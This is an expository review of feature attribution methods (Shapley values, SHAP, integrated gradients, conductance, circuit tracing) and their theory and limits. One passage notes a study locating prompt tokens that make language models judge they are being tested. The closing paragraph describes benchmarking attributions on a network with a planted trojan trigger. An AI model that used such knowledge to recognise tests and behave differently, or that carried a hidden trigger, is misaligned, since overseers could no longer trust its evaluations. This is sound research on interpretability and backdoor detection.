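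Lundberg and Lee state that, among explanations with their linear form, only the Shapley value satisfies local accuracy, missingness and consistency. They adapt a 1985 theorem by the economist Peyton Young. That theorem also required symmetry, which they argue is redundant given consistency.

Sundararajan and Najmi give a counterexample, a method that always switches the features on in the order x₁, x₂, x₃ and gives each the change in output it causes. For the product x₁x₂x₃, with every feature going from 0 to 1, the output stays at 0 until the last step, so the attributions are 0, 0 and 1, whereas the Shapley value gives each feature 1/3. The method is locally accurate because the changes add up to the total. It is also consistent because each attribution is a single change in output, and consistency only compares such changes between models.

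Van Batenburg's (2025) bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, repairs the theorem and confirms that symmetry is necessary. It uses a model that returns 3 with both features on, 1 with only one on and 0 with neither. Adding the features in a fixed order gives one a contribution of 2 and the other 1, although they play the same role. Lundberg and Lee's proof fails because it swaps the two features at one step, which already assumes the symmetry it is meant to derive.

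Restoring symmetry in its original form conflicts with missingness. Missingness assigns zero to an absent feature, but symmetry may require that feature to get as much as a present feature with the same effect. Van Batenburg shows that no method can satisfy missingness, this form of symmetry and local accuracy together. The repaired theorem therefore applies symmetry and consistency only to features present in the input. With these restrictions, the Shapley value is the unique solution. The proof turns each model into a cooperative game and uses Young's theorem.

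The thesis also corrects the formula in the SHAP paper, which applies the weights for sets without feature i to sets that include it. When all features are present, the SHAP paper's formula contains the factorial of −1. Software based on the standard Shapley formula does not have this error.

The corrected theorem still does not establish whether SHAP or integrated gradients is better, because consistency depends only on the outputs at the corners. With baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 3), the functions x₁²x₂ and 2x₁x₂ both equal 12 at the input and 0 at the other three corners. Consistency therefore requires them to have the same attributions, and Baseline Shapley gives 6 and 6 for both. Integrated gradients gives 8 and 4 for the first function and 6 and 6 for the second. It violates consistency because its attributions also depend on how the functions differ between the corners. Someone who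 considers those differences relevant has no reason to accept consistency as an axiom.

The theorem also assumes a fixed v, so it applies equally to the baseline, interventional and conditional versions. In the example with the unused feature, the attributions of 11.25 and 0 for x₁ are both Shapley values, and each is unique only for its own choice of v.

### What each method needs

Integrated gradients requires a differentiable model and access to its gradients. Baseline Shapley uses only the model's outputs, so a user can apply it to a model behind an online service, or to a combination of decision trees and neural networks, without knowing how the model works.

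Computing SHAP values exactly requires evaluating 2ⁿ combinations of n features, which is 1,024 for ten features and more than a billion for thirty. The computation needed for integrated gradients does not grow this way, so *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) uses it as a faster approximation to the Shapley value. The approximation works best when the model is close to additive or multilinear.

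One can also estimate the Shapley value by sampling orders. Each sampled order needs n + 1 outputs, and its contributions add up exactly to the output difference, as in each row of the table of the firm's spending. Even a single order has no completeness gap, although it may put the price's contribution at 44 or 82.5 instead of 62.3. The absence of a gap therefore doesn't show that the sample is large enough. To judge that, one has to check how much the attributions vary between samples.

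Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, switches random sets of features on and off and fits a linear model to the outputs. Sets with very few or very many features on get the most weight. The sets with all features off and all features on have infinite weight, which forces the fit to be locally accurate. With these weights, the fitted coefficients are the Shapley values if the sample includes every set, and estimates of them otherwise. In tests on decision trees, Kernel SHAP needed fewer model evaluations than sampling feature orderings to reach a similar accuracy.

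SHAP has its clearest practical advantage on tree models. Ordinary integrated gradients returns nothing useful for them, while their structure makes Shapley values fast to compute. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) presents Tree SHAP, an algorithm that counts how many feature sets of each size reach each leaf instead of going through the sets one by one. This reduces the running time from a multiple of 2ᴹ, where M is the number of features, to a multiple of D², where D is the depth of the trees. Tree SHAP took 0.08 seconds to explain a prediction by 1,000 trees of depth 10, with 100 features.

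The 2018 algorithm approximates the conditional version. If a tree splits on a feature that is off, the algorithm follows both branches and weights them by the number of training examples that went each way. Marzouk and colleagues prove that computing conditional values exactly is NP-hard for a decision tree when the distribution is a finite dataset, so a fast general algorithm is unlikely to exist. The baseline and interventional versions take polynomial time for single trees and for sums of trees that predict a number. For ensembles of trees that vote on a class, even Baseline Shapley is hard.

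Marzouk and colleagues prove that exact Shapley values are also hard to compute for several kinds of neural network, in some cases even with a single baseline. Software can therefore only approximate Shapley values for large networks, whereas integrated gradients needs a one-dimensional integral, and its numerical estimate usually converges with enough steps.

The methods also evaluate the model at different inputs. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that, with a black baseline, integrated gradients uses darker versions of a photograph, while Baseline Shapley mixes its pixels with black ones. They expect the mixtures to be less realistic. The same problem occurs in tables of data. If a driver of 20 has had a licence for one year and the baseline driver is 50 and has had one for 30 years, Baseline Shapley requires the model's premium for a 20-year-old with 30 years of driving experience. The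 midpoint of the straight line used by integrated gradients is a 35-year-old with 15.5 years of experience, which is possible. The interventional version of SHAP can also create impossible drivers. The conditional version avoids them if it has real data to average over, but it credits features that the model doesn't use.

### Deep SHAP

Deep SHAP combines Shapley values with DeepLIFT to approximate SHAP values faster for neural networks. It computes a Shapley value for each input to each small component of the network, such as a maximum, and divides each one by the change in that input to get a multiplier. It then multiplies these numbers backwards through the network, as the chain rule does with gradients.

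Because it works on components, its answer depends on how the network arranges the calculation. Sundararajan and Najmi explain this by analogy with the product x₁x₂x₃, where every feature goes from 0 to 1:

| Calculation | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x₁ × x₂) × x₃, one component at a time | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| x₁ × (x₂ × x₃), one component at a time | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Baseline Shapley for the whole function | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
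| Integrated gradients | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

In the first row, the last multiplication has two inputs, x₁x₂ and x₃, which get half each. The first half is then split between x₁ and x₂. The features have identical roles in the function, so both results break symmetry as well as implementation invariance. All four rows add up to 1, so local accuracy does not reveal the problem. SHAP's uniqueness theorem applies to the Shapley value of the whole model, not to this approximation.

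### Comparisons on fitted models

Feng, Zhou and colleagues at Wells Fargo compared Baseline Shapley and integrated gradients with the same baseline. They generated 10,000 data points from an additive function of five features, trained a ReLU network on them, and explained 100 inputs. The two methods give identical attributions for the true function, but the network only approximates it and contains small interactions. The resulting differences between the attributions were not substantial. In a second simulation, the function had eight features and included terms such as x₃x₄² and max(x₅, x₆). The two methods give different attributions for this function, and fitting a network did not make the differences much larger.

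Feng, Zhou and colleagues conclude that convenience should decide, and recommend Baseline Shapley because it also works for trees. That is reasonable for a bank with a few dozen features at most and many tree models. But the simulations had at most eight features, for which Baseline Shapley needs only 256 outputs per explanation, so they say little about images or text. The results are also differences in absolute terms, which makes it hard to judge how often the most important feature would change. (Their formula for the maximum contains a slip. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients credits x₁ when x₁ > x₂, not when x₁ + x₂ > 0.)

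More recently, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, trained small classifiers, called probes, to recognise positive film reviews from features of the internal activity of a language model, GPT-2 Small. For a linear probe, SHAP and integrated gradients gave the same attributions to within rounding, as the theory predicts. For a probe with a layer of ReLUs, the two methods' rankings of 116 features had a correlation of 0.62.

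This correlation does not isolate the effect of the two division rules. The researchers used Deep SHAP, an approximation, and averaged it over 100 reference examples. For integrated gradients, they used the mean of those examples as a single baseline, so the two sets of attributions probably also had different totals.

Xie and Al-Moubayed then increased the activity of each feature and measured how this changed GPT-2's preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful". The size of the effect correlated with the size of the attributions at 0.279 for SHAP and 0.278 for integrated gradients. The signs of neither method's attributions reliably predicted the direction of the effect. However, the attributions explained the probe, while the experiment measured GPT-2. The weak match could therefore mean that the probe and GPT-2 rely on different features, even if both methods describe the probe correctly.

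Other comparisons also use SHAP approximations. In the study of depression and brain recordings, Šarčević and Frid found that integrated gradients ranked the recording points much like two other methods, with rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.89, while Deep SHAP agreed noticeably less with all three. The disagreement could come from the Shapley value itself or from Deep SHAP's layer-by-layer approximation of it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that integrated gradients spread credit over more words than SHAP did in a classifier of harmful comments, but the comparison is qualitative and covers only a few examples.

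*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) tested how far the most important words, according to each method, accounted for a classifier's output on four text datasets. GradientSHAP and DeepLIFT did consistently worse than integrated gradients, but used about a tenth of the computation. Despite its name, GradientSHAP estimates expected gradients, so its lower score is not evidence against the Shapley value. The lower score may partly reflect the smaller amount of computation, since integrated gradients used 300 steps.

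## Language models and internal units

Integrated gradients changes each input gradually from a baseline value to its actual value. This works for a driver's mileage but not for a word, so for text the method integrates over the vectors that represent words, starting from a vector chosen to represent no word. The same mathematics can also divide the output difference among a network's internal units instead of its inputs.

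### From coordinates to tokens

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. This vector, called the token's embedding, is learned in training and often has several thousand coordinates. The coordinates can vary continuously, unlike entries in a vocabulary, so integrated gradients treats every coordinate of every embedding as a feature. With 4,000 coordinates per token, a text of 100 tokens has 400,000 features. The output to explain is usually the logit of a possible next token, or the difference between two such logits.

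A single coordinate rarely means anything to a reader, so the user adds up the attributions within each token:

token's contribution = Σⱼ (eⱼ − e'ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂eⱼ dα

Here e is the token's embedding and e' is the baseline vector in the same position. Completeness still holds because this step only groups the terms of a sum. Suppose a model takes token A, with embedding (a₁, a₂), and token B, with embedding (b₁, b₂), and computes a₁b₁ + a₂ − b₂. If A is (2, 1), B is (3, 4) and the baseline is all zeros, the output rises from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients assigns 3 and 1 to the coordinates of A, and 3 and −4 to those of B. The tokens therefore contribute 4 and −1, which add up to 3.

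Some researchers instead score a token by the length of its vector of attributions, the square root of the sum of their squares. This gives A about 3.2 and B 5. The scores lose their signs, no longer add up to 3, and reverse the order of the tokens. The length also depends on the choice of axes for the embedding space, while the sum does not, because it is the dot product of the token's displacement and its average gradient.

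*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) used token sums to find which parts of a prompt push two Phi-3 models towards judging that they are being tested. The top 5% of tokens carried about 70% of the signal in the smaller model and 45% in the larger one.

### The zero vector

The usual baseline for text puts the zero vector in every position. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a valid input, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so the zero vector is the limiting case of an unimportant word. In their translation system, they kept the start and end markers in the baseline and set only the other tokens to zero, so the markers received no attribution.

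This argument applies to the baseline but not to the path. Halving the embedding of "good" gives a vector that is not a word either, and that the model never received in training. A photograph at half brightness, by contrast, is still a photograph. The argument also assumes that a vector's length conveys importance. Many current models rescale each vector to a standard size before a layer processes it, which removes much of that information from the layer's input.

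Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, looked at the gradients along the path from zero in a LLaMA-3.2 model. Near the start of the path (α ≈ 0.01), the gradients were large and fell off roughly exponentially with a token's position in the text, so the earliest tokens dominated. They link this to attention sinks, the tendency of language models to direct much of their attention to the first tokens regardless of what they are. Further along the path, function words such as "and" often had the largest gradients. In one text, the gradient at the input attributed the prediction of "liberal" to "Columbia", while integrated gradients attributed it mostly to early tokens.

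The scoring may have made this worse, because Liu and colleagues used lengths instead of sums. Consider F = x₁/√(x₁² + x₂²), a simple case of rescaling. At (3, 4), the gradients are 0.128 and −0.096. At (0.03, 0.04), which is 1% of the way from zero to that point, they are 100 times larger, although F is 0.6 at both points. Multiplying these larger gradients by the distances of 3 and 4 gives 38.4 and −38.4, which sum to zero but form a vector of length 54. Rescaling can therefore create very large gradients near zero that barely affect a token's sum but dominate its length. This doesn't explain why early tokens stand out more than others, so token sums might still show the problem in a milder form.

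Liu and colleagues also compared integrated gradients with gradient times input on six models and two datasets (stories and translations). They set the embeddings of the highest-scoring tokens to zero and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. Integrated gradients did clearly worse in six of the twelve comparisons and clearly better in one. In the other five, the two methods scored within 0.01 of each other.

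When the test replaced removed tokens with padding tokens instead of zeros, the two methods scored almost the same on every Qwen and Gemma model. Integrated gradients' largest loss and only win had both been on Gemma models, so those results depended on how the test removed tokens. On the Llama models, integrated gradients still lost all four comparisons, but it used only 20 steps, and other researchers have used 500 for Llama models.

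### A mask token

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, use the embedding of a special mask token as the baseline for Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model. Training replaces a random share of the tokens, anywhere from none to all, with the mask token, and the model learns to predict the originals. The mask token's embedding therefore comes to represent "no information at this position".

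Most language models are autoregressive: they learn to predict each token from all the tokens before it. None of those earlier tokens are missing, so the model never learns a token that represents missing input. One could add a mask token to its vocabulary, but without further training the new embedding would be as arbitrary as the zero vector.

Only the two ends of the path are states the model was trained on, although Madsen and colleagues also write that the path consists of such states. Training swaps whole tokens, so it never gives the model a vector halfway between the mask token and "good". The mask token gives the comparison a clear meaning, but it doesn't guarantee that the gradients along the path are more sensible than those near zero.

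Their formula describes the path of one token but doesn't specify whether the other tokens change too. If the others keep their values, completeness makes the score equal to the change in the logit from masking that token alone, which can be computed by running the model twice, without any gradients. If all the tokens change together, the scores add up to the difference between the logits for the original and the fully masked text. The two interpretations can give different scores, as they do for the product x₁x₂.

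With autoregressive models, researchers often compare two real texts instead. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, pair "The parents" with "The parent" and explain the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". Both ends of the path are ordinary inputs, although the points between them are not. Only one token differs, so it receives the whole output difference. Attributing the difference to input tokens therefore reveals nothing new, and the more interesting question is which parts of the network use the plural noun to favor a plural verb.

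### Contributions of hidden units

To attribute an output to the units of a hidden layer, split the model into two stages, F(x) = G(H(x)). H computes the layer's values from the input, and G computes the output from those values. Lundstrom and colleagues review a measure called conductance, which gives unit j

Cⱼ = ∫₀¹ [∂G/∂Hⱼ] × [dHⱼ/dα] dα

The input still moves along the straight line from x' to x. At each point, the formula multiplies the unit's rate of change by the gradient of the output with respect to that unit. By the chain rule, the sum of these products over the layer's units is the output's rate of change along the line, so the units' contributions sum to F(x) − F(x').

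One can also divide each unit's conductance among the input features, which produces a grid with one entry for each pair of feature and unit. The entries for a feature sum to its integrated gradient, and the entries for a unit sum to its conductance.

The contributions of a layer's units sum to the full change in output only if the input affects the output entirely through that layer. Suppose F = h + x, where the unit h equals 2x. When x goes from 0 to 1, the output rises by 3, but h accounts for only 2 because the remaining 1 comes directly from x. Transformers, the standard design for language models, have a similar bypass around every layer, since each layer adds its result to a running total called the residual stream. The contributions of all the stream's coordinates at one depth sum to the full change in output, but those of a single layer's neurons generally do not. Adding the stream's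 totals from several depths would count the same change more than once.

Other measures with similar names can give different results, as with network B from the comparison with DeepLIFT. This network computes ReLU(h₁ − h₂), where h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 1) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂). When the input changes from (0, 0) to (3, 1), the hidden values change from (0, 0) to (2, 1) and the output changes from 0 to 1.

| Method | h₁ | h₂ | Total (output difference: 1) |
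|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients on the hidden layer | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Moving one hidden unit at a time | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Average gradient times total change | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Conductance counts only the second half of the path, where the output rises, h₁ grows by 1.5 and h₂ grows by 0.5. Integrated gradients on the hidden layer treats h₁ and h₂ as inputs and moves them in a straight line, so the output rises from the start. Moving one unit while holding the other at its final value measures the effect of resetting that unit.

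The method in the last row averages each unit's gradient as the input moves, then multiplies by the unit's total change. Arora and colleagues point out that this misstates the integral and is a reasonable approximation only if the unit changes at a fairly constant rate. In this example h₂ does, and its score of −0.5 matches its conductance. But h₁ stays at zero for the first third of the path, so it scores 1 instead of 1.5. Recent work on language models often uses this version, so the resulting scores may not add up to the output difference, even with unlimited steps.

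Lundstrom and colleagues tested whether conductance identifies important units. In ResNet-152, an image classifier, they ranked the units of a convolutional layer by average conductance and set them to zero in turn. Accuracy collapsed quickly when they started with the highest values, and fell more slowly than under random removal when they started with the lowest. In the second-to-last layer, the order made little difference.

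They also used the grid to find the units most associated with one part of an image. For a photograph of two traffic lights, they added up each unit's entries for the pixels around the right-hand light. After they removed the top 1% of units by this score, the attributions moved to the left-hand light, and the network's confidence rose from 0.981 to 0.996. Removing the top 1% by overall conductance scattered the attributions instead.

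### Matching baselines across layers

Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a separate argument for the straight line through the hidden layer. It argues that hidden layers have no natural axes, so attributions should behave sensibly when one rotates the coordinates. If an axis points straight from the baseline to the layer's actual values, that axis should get all the credit.

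Integrated gradients on the layer meets this condition because every perpendicular component has the same value for both inputs. Conductance doesn't meet it, as network B shows. The component perpendicular to (2, 1) is zero for both inputs, but conductance assigns it 0.3 of the output difference because it changes along the path between them.

Apollo Research concludes that only integrated gradients satisfies all of Apollo's conditions, but the proof relies on Friedman's theorem, which applies to networks only under further assumptions. The premise also fails for some layers because, as Arora and colleagues note, an activation function that acts on each neuron separately gives the neurons natural axes.

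Using a hidden layer as the input also means choosing a baseline for it, and an obvious choice, the average, can give different totals for different layers. Suppose h = ReLU(x) and F = 10h, and that x is −1 or 1 equally often in the data. For x = 1 the output is 10. The average of x is 0, which gives an output of 0, so x gets a contribution of 10. The average of h is 0.5, which gives an output of 5, so h gets a contribution of 5. The totals differ because the average of a layer's values is generally not what the network computes from the average input.

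Using a zero baseline at every layer can fail in the same way. A sigmoid turns 0 into 0.5, so a zero baseline before it does not match a zero baseline after it. The totals agree only if each layer's baseline is what the network computes from the previous layer's baseline, so the input baseline determines all the others. Apollo Research had found no principled way to choose the input baseline. When two real texts are compared, the baselines are automatically consistent, because running the second text through the network gives every unit its baseline value.

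Apollo Research wanted to measure how strongly units interact over a whole dataset. Positive and negative attributions from different inputs can cancel, so the researchers took the root mean square of each attribution across inputs, but the resulting scores are no longer complete.

### Tracing circuits

Researchers use these methods to find the circuits behind particular tasks. The direct approach, activation patching, is to run the model on one text, replace an internal value with its value from a second text, and see how the output changes. According to *Beyond Patching* (2026), patching takes one run per connection, while estimating all the effects from a gradient takes two forward passes and one backward pass in total.

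The estimate multiplies each unit's change between the two texts by its gradient on the original text. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains that this is unreliable where the gradient is close to zero. This is saturation again, and the remedy is the same as before, to average the gradient along a path between the two texts. A unit whose value is the same for both texts still scores zero after averaging.

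Arora and colleagues report how much the averaging helps in Llama 3.1, using tasks and baseline results from the benchmark *MIB* (2025). The benchmark keeps the highest-scoring parts of the network, called a circuit, and replaces the activity of the rest with activity from a second text. It then measures how much the behaviour differs from the full model's, averaged over circuits of different sizes. Lower scores are better, and selecting parts at random scores about 0.74.

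| Task | Neurons: one gradient | Neurons: integrated gradients | Connections: one gradient | Connections: integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a sentence with the right name | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Multiple choice | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Easier science questions | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Harder science questions | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
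| Average | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

For individual neurons, averaging gradients cuts the error by about a third on two tasks and hardly changes it on the others. For connections between larger components, averaging makes the mean result slightly worse. This version multiplies the average gradient by the total change. A version that moves the internal values directly did even worse, at 0.16. Saturation may matter less here than in the image experiments, because two texts that differ in a few words are much closer together than a photograph and a black image.

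Arora and colleagues recommend a different method, RelP, which matches the best average for connections, 0.08, with a single backward pass. It holds some parts of the calculation, such as the attention weights, constant at their values for the current text. Where two varying quantities still multiply each other, it halves the gradient. For x₁x₂ at (2, 3), gradient times input gives 6 and 6, and halving the gradient gives 3 and 3, the same as integrated gradients from zero. With a zero baseline, the contributions sum to the change in the model's output without any integration.

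In a test of subject-verb agreement, RelP reproduced the model's behaviour almost perfectly with about 200 neurons, and in nearly all settings it did better than integrated gradients computed with ten backward passes. But unlike integrated gradients, RelP depends on how the programmer wrote the function, because that determines which factors RelP holds constant.

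## What a complete attribution does and does not reveal about the model

When a model has only one feature, completeness determines the attribution. The function F(x) = x(4 − x) equals 0 at a baseline of x = 0 and 3 at an input of x = 3, so integrated gradients, SHAP and every other complete method give x a contribution of +3. But the output peaks at x = 2 and is falling at x = 3. Raising x to 3.5 lowers the output to 1.75, and raising it to 4 lowers the output to 0.

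Suppose x is an applicant's number of credit cards and F is part of a credit score. The +3 correctly compares an applicant who has three cards with someone who has none. But if the applicant takes it as advice to get a fourth card, they lose all three points.

A feature's contribution is its share of the difference between this output and the baseline output. The applicant, however, wants to know what the output would be if a feature now changed. With one feature, the contribution divided by the distance from the baseline is the average slope between the two points, here 3/3 = 1. The effect of changing the feature depends on the slope at the input and beyond, which is −2 at x = 3. In a linear model the two slopes are equal, so it is easy to confuse a feature's contribution with the effect of changing it.

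Even in a linear model, a feature's contribution can have the opposite sign from its slope. With a baseline of 10,000 miles, the contribution of mileage is −40 dollars for a driver who covers 8,000 miles, although each extra mile raises the premium by two cents. The contribution is negative because the driver's mileage is below the baseline.

Changing the baseline doesn't solve the problem. For the credit score at x = 3, baselines of 0, 1 and 2 give contributions of +3, 0 and −1, while the slope at the input stays at −2.

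### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that this is a general problem. They ask what a user can infer from the attributions for an input x about the model's behaviour in a neighbourhood around x. One of their tasks is recourse, where the user wants to know whether raising a feature, such as income, would raise or lower the output. Another is finding spurious features, where the user wants to know whether the output depends at all on a feature, such as a watermark on a photograph.

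One of the theorem's four premises is that the method is complete, meaning that its contributions add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baselines. This includes methods that use a single baseline.

The method must also be linear for additive models, which sum one curve per feature. This means that each feature must get the same contribution as it would in a model made up of its curve alone. Together with completeness, this condition determines every contribution in an additive model. Integrated gradients and interventional SHAP meet the condition. Conditional SHAP does not, because it can give a nonzero contribution to a feature that the model ignores.

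The remaining premises are that some of the baselines lie outside the neighbourhood and that the class of possible models includes piecewise linear functions, as the class of ReLU networks does.

The proof relies on being able to change a model outside the neighbourhood without changing it inside. The models in this table have one feature, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 3, and the neighbourhood runs from 2.5 to 3.5. Each model's graph consists of two straight lines that meet at 2.5.

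| Behaviour near the input | F(0) | F(2.5) | F(3) | F(3.5) | Contribution of x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | +3 |
| Flat | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | +3 |
| Falling | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 | +3 |
| Falling, with a higher baseline output | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 | −3 |

A feature can have a contribution of +3 whether the output rises, stays flat or falls near the input. The two falling models are identical throughout the neighbourhood of the input, yet their contributions have opposite signs. The argument extends to many features by adding up one such curve for each. Under the linearity premise, each contribution depends only on that feature's own curve, so any combination of contributions and local behaviours is possible.

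Bilodeau and colleagues express the result in terms of tests. A test is a rule, possibly randomized, for deciding from a feature's attribution whether the output varies with that feature near x. Its sensitivity is the probability of detecting a real effect, and its specificity is the probability of correctly finding none. Both are worst cases over all the models in the class.

The attribution is +3 for both the flat and falling models, so a test based on the attributions must report an effect with the same probability, p, for both. Its sensitivity is then at most p and its specificity at most 1 − p, so they sum to at most 1. Random guessing that reports an effect with probability p reaches a sum of exactly 1 without any information about the model, so by this measure no test based on the attributions is better than random guessing.

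An obvious test, reporting an effect whenever the contribution is larger than 1 in magnitude, is even less accurate than flipping the coin. It is wrong about the flat model, so its specificity is 0. It also misses any model whose output falls near the input but equals 3 at both the baseline and the input, so its sensitivity is 0 too.

An attribution can mislead even when the model is a polynomial, which cannot be changed in one region without changing elsewhere. This rules out models like those in the proof, which may look contrived because they behave one way inside the neighbourhood and another way outside it. The credit score is a polynomial, and with a baseline of 0 and inputs spread evenly between 0 and 4, the contribution is always positive, but the output is falling for half of the inputs.

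### Tests on trained networks

The theorem shows that misleading models exist, but not that training produces them. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore repeatedly trained neural networks to high accuracy on real data, including wine-quality measurements and the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They computed SHAP values and integrated gradients for various features and compared them with the networks' behaviour near the input. The recourse task was to tell whether the output was increasing or decreasing, and the spurious-feature task was to tell whether it was flat or varying.

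For both methods, sensitivity and specificity added up to roughly 1, as they would if a coin flip decided each answer. A test's accuracy could exceed 50%, but only because the cases were unbalanced. For example, if the output varies with 80% of the features, a user who always answers "varying" is right 80% of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues found that the attributions did not beat guessing on accuracy either.

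The theorem does not cover the plain gradient, which is not complete. For very small changes to the input, the gradient is the more natural guide because it measures the slope at the input itself. Integrated gradients averages slopes along the whole path from the baseline to the input.

These experiments are more worrying in practice than the theorem because they involve ordinary trained networks. Integrated gradients did clearly better than chance in the pixel-removal tests described earlier, but those tests measured something different. Miglani and colleagues, for instance, set pixels to zero, which was also their baseline, so they tested the comparison that the attributions describe, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues tested small moves in either direction from the input.

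### What the theorem leaves standing

A complete attribution still accounts for the change in output. In all three models with a baseline output of 0, the output rose by 3, and x was the only feature that changed. The poster for the theorem quotes the 2017 paper's statement that people can use integrated gradients for "accounting the contributions of each feature" and presents it as a false implication. That objection is too broad, because the mistake is only in concluding from a near-zero contribution that the model does not use the feature near the input.

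By the dummy axiom, a feature that the model never uses gets exactly zero. So if a driver's postcode gets a non-zero contribution, the premium must depend on postcode somewhere between the baseline and the input. This inference is safe except at the creases where software has to choose a gradient. A feature that the model does use can also get zero, as age did in the earlier example with drivers of 25 and 75.

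As a test of whether the model uses a feature at all, integrated gradients has a worst-case specificity of 1 and a worst-case sensitivity of 0. A test that always returns "unused" has the same worst-case rates, but it never finds a used feature, whereas every positive finding from integrated gradients is conclusive. Worst-case rates are a harsh standard for a tool that people may use only to look for positive findings.

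For counterfactual questions, though, running the model is usually simpler. Someone who wants to know what a fourth credit card would do can change x from 3 to 4 and read off the result. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that repeated evaluations can also test whether a model relies on a spurious feature, provided there is a limit on how steep the model can be. With that limit, a change in output has to extend over a minimum share of the neighbourhood. If that share is a fifth, one random evaluation has an 80% chance of missing the effect, but twenty have about a 1% chance of all missing it. If the feature has no effect, the evaluations never show one.

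This approach needs more evaluations as the number of features grows. At twenty evaluations per pixel, an image with 10,000 pixels needs 200,000, while integrated gradients needs perhaps 100 gradient calls. Testing one feature at a time can also miss effects that appear only when several features change together, like those of the two offences under the capped surcharge.

Attributions can still help when a user has a particular change in mind. If the user takes the changed input as the baseline, the contributions sum to the difference between the two outputs. For the product x₁x₂ at (2, 3), moving to (1, 1) would lower the output by 5, of which integrated gradients assigns 2 to x₁ and 3 to x₂. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the baseline now depends on the change the user is considering.

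None of these methods determines what would happen outside the model. Sarpong and Commey warn against confusing an attribution with a causal effect, which depends on assumptions about how the data arise. An applicant who pays off a loan may also use up her savings, so her new score can differ from the one the model gives when only the debt changes.

### Whether completeness is worth wanting

One commenter on Apollo Research's LessWrong post was sceptical of integrated gradients because it uses the derivative at the baseline, which they saw no reason to care about. They also did not think completeness was a property "we need/want", and doubted that any sensible method could achieve it. They had the same doubt about attribution in general, including attribution in decision making.

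The commenter asked whether this scepticism also applied to Shapley values in ordinary cooperative games. They defended completeness as a way of normalising attributions, arguing that numbers without any bound hardly deserve to be called attributions. But they were tentative, and pointed out that the post's title calls integrated gradients only a "decent" method.

The argument from normalisation is weaker than it seems because completeness fixes the sum of the contributions without limiting the size of any of them. In the earlier example, contributions of 100 and −94 summed to an output of 6. A known total matters most when someone has to account for an amount, such as a surcharge. A researcher who only wants to rank the units in a network by their effects may not need one.

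The objection about the baseline also depends on the question. In the credit score example, the slope at x = 0 matters when comparing someone who has three cards with someone who has none, because the output also rose near x = 0, although that slope is irrelevant to someone who already has three cards.

Resetting a unit to its baseline takes one run of the model, so it is faster than integrated gradients for a single connection between two units. For all the connections between two layers of d units each, according to the commenters in the discussion, resetting takes d² runs, while integrated gradients takes d times the number of integration steps, with a forward and a backward pass at each step. With 1,000 units per layer and 20 steps, resetting takes a million runs, and integrated gradients takes 20,000 passes in each direction.

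Another reply in the same discussion notes that the coordinate condition Apollo Research uses to justify the straight line gives all the credit to an axis that points from the baseline to the layer's actual values. For a single input, this direction is therefore always identified as the one that mattered in the layer, whatever the network computes. Researchers have to compare many inputs to learn which directions a network reuses.

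### The lack of ground truth

For a trained network, nobody has a list of correct contributions to check the attributions against. People often judge an attribution by whether it highlights the object in a photograph, but this assumes that the network relies on the object.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows that a convincing picture can be wrong, using handwritten digits with a patch added in the corner. An edge detector, which does not use the network, produced a more convincing picture than the attributions that correctly highlighted the patch. The researchers could tell which picture was right only because they had added the patch and could remove it from the test images.

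One proposed check compares attributions for a trained network with those for a network with random weights. If the two look alike, the attributions may reflect the image more than the network. But this check can also mislead, as a variant of the altered digits shows. The researchers scattered noise over each image, with a brightness that encoded the digit, and trained a network to more than 99% accuracy. Expected gradients gave similar pictures for this network and for an untrained one that did no better than chance. The similarity came from the design of the images, so it did not show that the method ignored the network.

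The same article discusses a proposal by Hooker and colleagues that avoids testing a model on unfamiliar images. They remove the highest-ranked features from both the training and the test data, train a new model, and measure how much accuracy falls. But a remaining feature may contain the same information as a removed one. Suppose two features are nearly identical and the original model uses only one. An attribution that credits this feature is correct. After the feature is removed, though, the new model can use the other and be just as accurate, so the test counts the correct attribution as a failure.

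Researchers can get closer to ground truth by building a known cause into the model. *EIS IV A Spotlight on Feature Attribution Saliency* describes a test of 16 attribution methods from the Captum library on a network with a planted trojan, which makes the network give a particular answer when the input contains a trigger pattern. The correct attribution map is 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere, and the test measures each attribution's average distance from it.

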